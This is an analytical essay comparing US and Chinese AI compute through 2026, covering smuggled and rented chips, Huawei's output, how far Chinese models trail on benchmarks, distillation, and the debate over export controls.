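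Counting chips by who uses them attributes some to a different country. Oracle's cluster in Johor, which serves ByteDance, is American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. ChinaTalk estimated all the computing power Chinese companies could use in April 2026. Its estimate includes about 460,000 H100e of legally imported chips, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and just over 1 million rented abroad. The total is 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Without the rented chips it is 1.8 million, or 9 per cent of the world total, which agrees well with the customs count.

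A reader of that article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese government official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. If the official meant 16-bit operations, the figure equals 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China. If he meant 8-bit operations, it equals 800,000 H100e.

A second ChinaTalk article estimated China's computing power from demand. It estimated that Chinese users' requests keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Inference chips are idle part of the time, so the article raised this to 431,000, then added 128,000 for training. It assumed that only 20 per cent of the country's chips are in use at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million. The total would be 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent. Because the result depends largely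 on a guess about how many chips are in use, its agreement with the first article is weak support for either estimate.

The 16-fold lead must refer to something narrower than total computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the Institute for Progress study, says it refers to compute for training. The same study puts all the compute available to China at 4.6 million H100e. Sixteen times that would be 74 million, but the whole world would have only 66 million by the end of 2026 even if its 20 million H100e grew 3.3-fold in a year. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript, gives 16 as the ratio of all AI computing power, which is hard to reconcile with these totals.

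The choice of measure could decide whether a law permits a sale. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes a letter from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposing to cap China's total AI compute at 10 per cent of American capacity. China is already over that cap according to the customs figures, which put it at 14 per cent of the American total, but could buy more according to the ownership figures, which put it at about 7 per cent.

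### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips was smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China.

Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. Nearly nine tenths of these come from two cases. In one, the US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, had imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centres appeared to hold. Courts have yet to test most of the allegations, and some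 of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI lowered the total. It then scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and reporters catch about a quarter of it but allowing for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

The other estimate starts from China's grey market. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handled (between about 200 and 12,000 a year). It also allowed for buyers who arranged their own imports, and reached a median of 700,000. The two medians are close, but some cases appear in both calculations, and each estimate's range spans roughly a factor of ten.

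Trade statistics offer a rough check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade figures from two countries often disagree, but rarely by a factor of six. At the value per chip in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, over a quarter of Epoch AI's median.

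Adding the low, middle and high estimates of smuggled chips to what Chinese companies own would cut the ownership ratio from about 14 to 11, 8 or 5. Smuggling alone can account for most of the disagreement over the size of the American lead. But smuggled chips may be less useful than the same number of legal ones, because Nvidia won't service large clusters of them and ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers can repair them.

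### Compute rented abroad

Rented chips are newer than most chips in China and sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026 but a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100e. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those developers could only have rented or smuggled the chips.

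According to the delay formula, losing a third of its frontier compute would set China back about five months at 2.5-fold annual growth, close to the six months in the article's title. Losing a fifth of all its compute would set it back about three months.

In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third. The rented amount has since risen only from about 1 million to 1.2 million H100e, so the share fell because ChinaTalk now thinks China has far more computing power from other sources. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, the total is 6 million, more than twice the April figure. Huawei's entire expected output for 2026 would explain only 880,000 of the increase. Either smuggling and other Chinese production rose steeply, or the new model gives higher estimates for sources already counted in April. The Institute for Progress figure of 4.6 million is about halfway between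 ChinaTalk's two totals.

The institute expected rented compute to grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, and China's total to reach 8.8 million, with about 65 per cent of it on American-designed chips. BIS issued its remote-access rule a few weeks later, so these forecasts are too high if the bureau enforces the rule. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, cites a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot, who warned that losing all its overseas compute could stretch the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. The consultant Paul Triolo said in the same article that the effect would vary by developer, and that Moonshot and Alibaba depended more on overseas data centres.

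### Huawei's limits

How fast China can add compute without foreign chips depends mostly on Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would therefore provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Using Epoch AI's highest estimate for Huawei and its lowest for Nvidia raises that figure to only 6 per cent.

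High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit for now, so Epoch AI based its forecast on how much of it Huawei can obtain. The last column converts Epoch AI's chip counts into computing power using the chips' rated speeds.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Rough compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
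| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Chips that use foreign HBM provide over two fifths of this compute, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of that memory in 2026. Chips that use Chinese HBM provide only about a seventh. The 950PR avoids the shortage by using slower memory, which suits the stage of inference when a model processes a request. It is less suited to the next stage, when the model generates its answer and has to fetch data from memory repeatedly.

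Chip speed should account for more of Nvidia's lead over Huawei by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as the Chinese memory maker CXMT and others expand. Meanwhile, its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia a 99-fold lead, so Epoch AI puts Huawei's output that year at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's if Huawei uses only Chinese memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of HBM, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

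Huawei's chips are slower because its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC's leading process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Huawei can join more pieces of silicon in one package, but each added piece raises the chance of a defect. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030, about two years after Nvidia is expected to do the same.

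Huawei's past output is also uncertain. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites an American government estimate of 200,000 AI chips for all of China in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone is 800,000. If the extra 600,000 were all Ascend 910Cs, they would add about 460,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of the customs count's figure for China. McGuire treated 800,000 as a deliberately high assumption, so Epoch AI's forecast of a small Huawei share doesn't depend on a low count of Huawei's chips.

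### Horinger from above

Huawei is building one of its largest AI data centres at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's power capacity at 170 megawatts and its computing power at 81,000 H100 equivalents, which is 7 per cent of the computing power at Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site in Tennessee.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of Epoch AI's study, explains how analysts count and measure the cooling equipment in satellite images to find out how much heat a building can shed. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates the power supply. Four heavily cooled buildings could support 286 megawatts, and three were running by August 2026. The substation can supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230, so the estimate is probably about right.

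The images also show when a building starts operating. In March 2026 Building 4 had its cooling towers, but Epoch AI saw no water vapour above them and a crane still stood over the roof. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked in front, so Epoch AI counted the building as operational. The campus's computing power grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August.

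Satellite images can't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI infers from Huawei's sales and the usual lag before installation that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. It also assumes that 76 per cent of the racks are occupied, a figure reported for the whole district. If every rack were full, the site would hold about 107,000 H100e.

Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, roughly half as many as Colossus 1. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, half of what Colossus 1 had in the summer of 2025.

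Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia running Huawei chips is larger than Horinger, with 123,000 H100e, and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. ByteDance may be using it. DeepSeek plans its own site in Ulanqab with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). At rated speed, these would add about 80,000 H100e, four times DeepSeek's present stock. But The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says partial operation could begin only in late 2027 or early 2028, and DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan.

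### What the H200s would add

After President Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, McGuire calculated that three million of the chips would give China 3 million H100e in 2026. He assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which at rated speeds come to about 1.3 million and 2.0 million H100e. With the H200s, China would acquire about 4.3 million H100e in 2026. McGuire concluded that China could not make that much by itself in a single year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the H200s equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times the size of Colossus 1.

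If the 879,868 chips that BIS approved were all H200s and all arrived in 2026, China would acquire about 2.2 million H100e that year on McGuire's assumptions. That is slightly more than Huawei would make in 2027, so the licences would bring China's supply forward by a little over a year, compared with two or three years for three million chips. On Epoch AI's lower forecast, the approved chips would match Huawei's entire output for 2026.

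The effect on the national ratio depends on how fast the American stock grows in the meantime. Suppose that China starts 2026 with 2 million H100e and adds only Huawei's 880,000, while the United States starts with 14.4 million and receives 72 per cent of Nvidia's output for the year:

| H200s delivered to China in 2026 | Chinese stock at the end of 2026 (H100e) | National ratio | Cut in China's delay |
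|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 million | 10.8 | – |
| 80,000, roughly what Nvidia's revenue implies | 3.0 million | 10.5 | Less than two weeks |
| 879,868, all those approved | 3.8 million | 8.2 | About three and a half months |
| 3 million, McGuire's case | 5.9 million | 5.3 | About nine months |

Comparing the approved chips with end-2025 stocks had given a larger cut of five months. The table still overstates the effect because it leaves out American purchases of chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU shipments alone came to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the compute BIS approved for China.

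An H200 may be worth more to a Chinese developer than its rating suggests. The Institute for Progress expected H200s to let Chinese developers build clusters that perform about as well as the top American ones, at roughly 50 per cent higher cost. Huawei's chips are harder to use this way. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites DeepSeek tests in which an Ascend 910C reached about 60 per cent of an H100's performance, although its rated speed is 76 per cent of the H100's. It also describes Huawei's software as prone to crashes and poorly documented.

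### Will power and larger clusters favour China?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks such comparisons underrate China. He argued on a podcast that AI work can run on many chips in parallel, so China could link four or ten times as many weak chips, "because energy's free". Liao makes a similar case for judging Huawei by its systems in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*. Faster links, shared memory and better software could get more useful work out of individually poor chips. Nvidia's closest equivalent to Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix has 72 chips.

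In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, the investor Shayne Heffernan puts more weight on electricity. He writes that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be short of about 49 gigawatts by 2028. At the computing power per gigawatt that OpenAI achieved at the end of 2025, that much electricity would run about 45 million H100e, more than twice all the AI compute sold by that date. If American companies had to leave chips idle on that scale, counts of chips sold would greatly exaggerate their lead.

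However, cheap power and better links don't give China more chips. It would need about 12.4 million more H100e to match what the United States had at the end of 2025. At Horinger's efficiency, these would draw about 26 gigawatts, which China could probably supply. But Huawei would need 14 years to make them at its 2026 rate of production. Heffernan himself estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity.

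The argument is stronger for the 2030s. China may have its own advanced lithography machines by then, and Huawei's stacked chips could make up for part of SMIC's disadvantage. McGuire expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 until the Ascend 960 in late 2027, but Huawei now promises the training version of that chip for the first quarter of 2027. The earlier date does not speed up the supply of memory Huawei needs to make the chip in large numbers.

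CXMT's output of working HBM in 2027 and 2028 would be the best early test of the forecast that Huawei's output will be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's. If China made several times as much HBM as Epoch AI expects, Huawei could build far more chips, and the forecast would be too low. Teardowns of new Ascend chips would show whether their memory and silicon came from Chinese factories.

The clustering argument has to be tested differently, by measuring how much of its rated speed a cluster of 100,000 or more Ascend chips achieves during a long training run, and how often it stops. Outside engineers have not yet tested Huawei's hardware at that scale. If such a cluster performed nearly as well as an Nvidia one, H100e would be a fair measure of Chinese capacity, and the main disadvantages of Huawei's weaker chips would be higher spending and power use.

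The most useful measure of the electricity shortage is the number of chips American companies have bought but cannot power. Subtracting the working capacity visible in satellite images from the capacity sold would give a rough estimate. Shortages would still have to last for years to cancel an American lead of this size, and American companies could install some of the idle chips in other countries.

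Rented compute is the easiest gap to fill, because data-centre operators already know who their customers are. Operators that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale must have licences by 17 February 2027 to continue, and BIS should learn from the applications of those that comply how much overseas capacity is involved. If BIS or Congress published the totals, analysts could replace the least certain part of the Chinese count with a measurement.

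## Whether the compute gap shows in the models

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, by the customs count. If each year both stocks grow 2.5-fold and training methods improve threefold, the delay formula gives a lag of about a year. Most tests in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, which is a smaller lag than the formula predicts.

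### How far behind the Chinese models are

Most of these tests compare open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, with closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. This is roughly a comparison between China and the United States, because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, although OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models too.

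Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. The lag of any one model is much less certain. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing developer Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the error range on that score runs from 148 to 159, which extends from below the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, to above that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6.

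A short lag in time can also coincide with a large gap in scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. By then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

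The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. It used a statistical method from school examinations, which treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

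V4 Pro's distance from the American models depended heavily on the subject:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
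| Moving programs to another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro matched American models released two months earlier. CAISI's figure is more credible than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and kept PortBench private so that no developer could train for it. But CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, and a user who cared only about mathematics would find V4 Pro slightly better than Opus 4.6.

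Governments closely watch the hacking ability of open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports tests of two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. The institute also tested the models in simulated company networks, one of which requires a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking in its own time, so V4 Pro's lag on long attacks exceeds the institute's headline range of four to seven months.

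| Test | Chinese or open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, nine benchmarks in five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI, long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
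| UK AISI, long simulated attack | DeepSeek V4 Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The Chinese models lag least on familiar questions with short answers and most on long or unfamiliar tasks. UK AISI measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap it measures has since narrowed. But it warns that two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps it has seen. It also warns that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match those models.

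The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 briefly suggested that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models in the evaluator Arena's tests of building web pages and other user interfaces. A week after the release, British and American officials published a joint test of its hacking ability. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one part of the test, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

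K3 also fell quickly in the general rankings, from third in July to ninth by mid-September, as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Even so, the newspaper counts a report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI among those describing China as erasing the American lead. The institute's AI Index for 2025, which Jin and colleagues cite, found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed from 8 to 1.7 per cent on some benchmarks. Percentage gaps shrink when both models approach full marks, as in V4 Pro's mathematics results, so they can make the trailing model look closer than it is.

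By the end of November the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of this 18-point difference arose because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in a way that hurt the Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months, but gives no calculation.

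Official tests of Chinese models are still rare. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated for months to publish the results.

### What ratio would produce such a lag?

The delay formula can also give the ratio of American to Chinese compute implied by the lag between their models. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year and methods improving threefold, a four-month lag corresponds to a ratio of 2.0 and an eight-month lag to a ratio of 3.8. Chinese models therefore perform as if China had between a quarter and a half of America's compute, although it has about a seventh.

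That mismatch is modest, and most of it could disappear if the formula used the faster growth rate of frontier training runs. The formula would then give a lag of less than nine months, close to CAISI's result.

The mismatch is much larger for individual developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 87 times the compute that DeepSeek's founder reportedly claimed in the summer of 2026. Under the formula, that ratio corresponds to a lag of more than two years, but CAISI measured eight months. If most of DeepSeek's chips arrived as late as its founder said, it had even less compute when it trained V4.

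### Training with less compute

Chinese developers do train strong models with far less compute than their American rivals. Epoch AI's data include estimates of the total number of arithmetic operations in some training runs:

| Model | Release | Operations in training | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | February 2025 | 33 × 10²⁴ | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 500 × 10²⁴ | 147.4 |
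| Qwen3-235B (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (US) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 66 × 10²⁴ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it with an eleventh of the training compute. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, the later date explains a factor of about 1.7. The remaining factor of nearly 7 must have another explanation, unless the estimate of GPT-5's training compute, which Epoch AI labels speculative, is far too high.

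Some of the compute gap may reflect inefficient use by American companies. xAI is thought to have used about 86 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot used for K2.5, and Grok 4 scored slightly lower. A company with plenty of chips can accept an inefficient run if it gets the model out sooner. Followers also need fewer experiments, because they can already see from the leaders' products which approaches work. This could save them a lot of compute, since OpenAI's experiments used more compute in 2024 than its final training runs.

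DeepSeek also engineered V3 to need less computing power. According to Mynavi News' *中国AIは本当にOpenAIに追いついたのか？* (2026), only the necessary parts of the model run for each request, and DeepSeek reduced the memory and communication the chips needed. The main training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which DeepSeek's reported stock of 20,000 chips could repeat in about six days. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and leaves out the rest of the research.

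These figures explain how a developer with few chips can build a good model, and why a country's total stock of chips is a poor guide to any one training run. But pre-training, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, is taking a smaller share of the leaders' compute. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training fell from 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026. Post-training, which refines the model for particular tasks, rose from about 5 to 55 per cent. If that is right, efficient pre-training will save Chinese developers less than it used to.

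Better researchers could in principle make up for missing chips. Qian doubts that China has this advantage, because 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. The compute shortage makes it harder for Chinese companies to recruit, because their researchers have less freedom to try new ideas.

### Learning from American models

Developers can save compute in post-training through distillation, training one model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. OpenAI has accused people associated with Moonshot of distillation. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also accused Chinese developers of extracting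 capabilities from American models.

Moonshot attributes K3's performance to its own changes to the model's design. The accusations can't show how much distillation contributed, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure what the developer gained from them. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse.

Better evidence comes from what happened when distillation became harder. The Reuters report *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published in The Business Times, says that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the company blamed this partly on better American safeguards against distillation. Another source said that Moonshot had slowed down for the same reason and had begun to distil models from Google and Meta. If these unnamed sources are right, both companies relied on American models enough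 that the safeguards slowed their work.

Distillation would also help explain why the lag is months long and seldom disappears. A developer can't copy a model's answers until it can use the model, and then it has to collect the data, train and test. V4 Pro's weaker results on private tests fit this explanation too, although tuning a model for public benchmarks would produce the same pattern without distillation.

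### Chips from abroad

Rented and smuggled chips explain less than a comparison with chips owned by Chinese companies suggests, because the customs count probably already includes most of the smuggled ones. Counting all the chips the companies can use, rather than only those they own, cuts the ratio from about 14 to about 6 and the lag from nearly 16 months to 11. Compared with the customs ratio of 7.2, it shortens the lag by only about a month.

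Some developers, though, rely heavily on foreign chips. Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers. According to The Business Times, if Moonshot lost that access completely, Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall, and its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the American rule on remote access took effect, and has been looking for capacity in Europe.

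Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin quotes, expects the two American measures to disrupt different stages of training. Safeguards against distillation would disrupt post-training, which would soon delay smaller updates. Losing overseas compute would disrupt the large pre-training runs behind flagship models, and the effect would take longer to appear.

### Serving customers

A chip shortage can limit a company's sales even if it hardly affects its model's benchmark scores. A benchmark tests one copy of the model on a limited number of tasks, while the company needs enough chips to serve everyone using the model at the same time.

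According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about 10 times as much from AI as China's six leading AI companies. That ratio falls between the customs ratio of 7.2 and the ownership ratio of 14. Weak Chinese models don't explain the revenue gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

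But chips are only one possible reason for the difference. Mynavi News points out that many multinational companies choose American suppliers for their auditing, data storage and links to existing office software. Revenue also understates how much people use Chinese models, because other companies can run an open-weight model and keep the income.

Low prices have the same effect. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of that difference reflects the higher price of a stronger model. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of about the same ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. A low price doesn't prove that a developer has chips to spare, since it may be selling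 at a loss or to very few customers.

Serving models to users takes a lot of compute. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI's service for software developers handled more than 15 billion tokens (pieces of words) a minute, over 150 times the 100 million that UK AISI allowed each model per simulated attack. In January, meeting daily demand already took most of the compute available to Alibaba's Qwen team.

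The compute gap therefore probably shows more clearly in how much work each country's AI can do than in how well one copy performs.

### What studies say the controls caused

None of these comparisons shows what export controls did, because nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without them. Researchers have to look for a comparison group that the controls affected less.

Jin and colleagues used records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They looked at the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised chip factories, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They counted forks, which are copies that programmers make of a shared project to use or change it. For each group of projects, they compared the number of forks with the number in the week before the event.

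Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among programmers assigned to China, and by 0.012 among those assigned to the United States. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork a week for every eight projects. The researchers also subtracted the same difference for projects unrelated to language models, to remove the effect of anything that made Chinese programmers more active in general. The divergence was largest around the events that directly restricted advanced chips.

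The design has several weaknesses:

- The researchers guessed a programmer's country from the time of day. Every fork up to the hour of 17:00 counted as Chinese and every later one as American. If the records use Greenwich time, as GitHub's normally do, the Chinese group includes most of Europe's working day and the morning on America's east coast.
- China's National Day holiday fell in the week before the October 2022 controls, which is the baseline for that event. Forks would have risen afterwards anyway. The comparison with other projects corrects for this only if the holiday affected both kinds of project equally.
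- The first two events were only eight weeks apart, so five weeks after one overlaps with five weeks before the other.

Errors in assigning countries would usually make the two groups look more alike, so any real difference could be larger than the estimate, but the holiday could have inflated the estimate. Jin and colleagues claim only an association.

They also found that Chinese researchers wrote more papers than before, relative to Americans, on ways to save compute, such as compressing models or running them on phones. This evidence is weaker because the study measures how the difference between the number of Chinese and American papers changed, and China's output of AI papers was growing quickly on all subjects. That difference could have grown even if Chinese researchers' interests stayed the same.

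The GitHub study therefore partly separates the effect of the controls from other causes, but only for programmers' interest in open models. It doesn't measure whether Chinese models got better or worse. Jin and colleagues also cite a study by Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) as evidence that American restrictions led Chinese companies to replace foreign technology with their own. That doesn't show how the restrictions affected the models either, because a company can replace a foreign supplier without keeping up with the frontier.

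The remote-access rule of November 2026 offers a better test. The consultant Paul Triolo noted that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than developers that also train on Chinese chips. If those two fall further behind on the same private benchmarks in 2027 while the others keep pace, the loss of overseas compute is the likely reason. American safeguards against distillation complicate the comparison, since they tightened in the same months and Anthropic accused both companies of distillation. Z.ai can help separate the two effects because Anthropic accused it too, but it works with Huawei's chips.

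### The dispute over the controls

Supporters say the controls preserve a lead that is becoming more valuable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a version of this argument in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes. He wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible so they have room to slow down and make AI safer. A lead of a few months would matter even more if AI began to speed up AI research.

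The best evidence that the compute gap shows in the models is that Moonshot reportedly expects losing overseas chips would double the time between its major models. Chinese developers also say they are short of compute, and no broad measure shows them level with American developers. The gap is widest in long, difficult hacking tasks, the area that worries governments most.

Critics can reply that Chinese models were only months behind after four years of controls, and that the gap narrowed on UK AISI's tests. Supporters answer that the controls were never tight enough to test whether they work, because Chinese companies spent those years buying the H800 and H20, smuggling in chips, and renting chips abroad. Both points are sound. A lag of four to eight months could exist whether the controls did nothing or prevented China from catching up.

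People in Washington told Qian that a larger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none had a clear idea of how large it should be. Without a target, they can justify further controls however large the lead is.

Critics argue that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. DeepSeek and Z.ai are working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips, and DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's tools to Huawei's. Moonshot, which had relied on foreign chips, reportedly plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training models on their chips. Programmers who learn Huawei's tools may not come back to Nvidia even if Washington lifts the controls.

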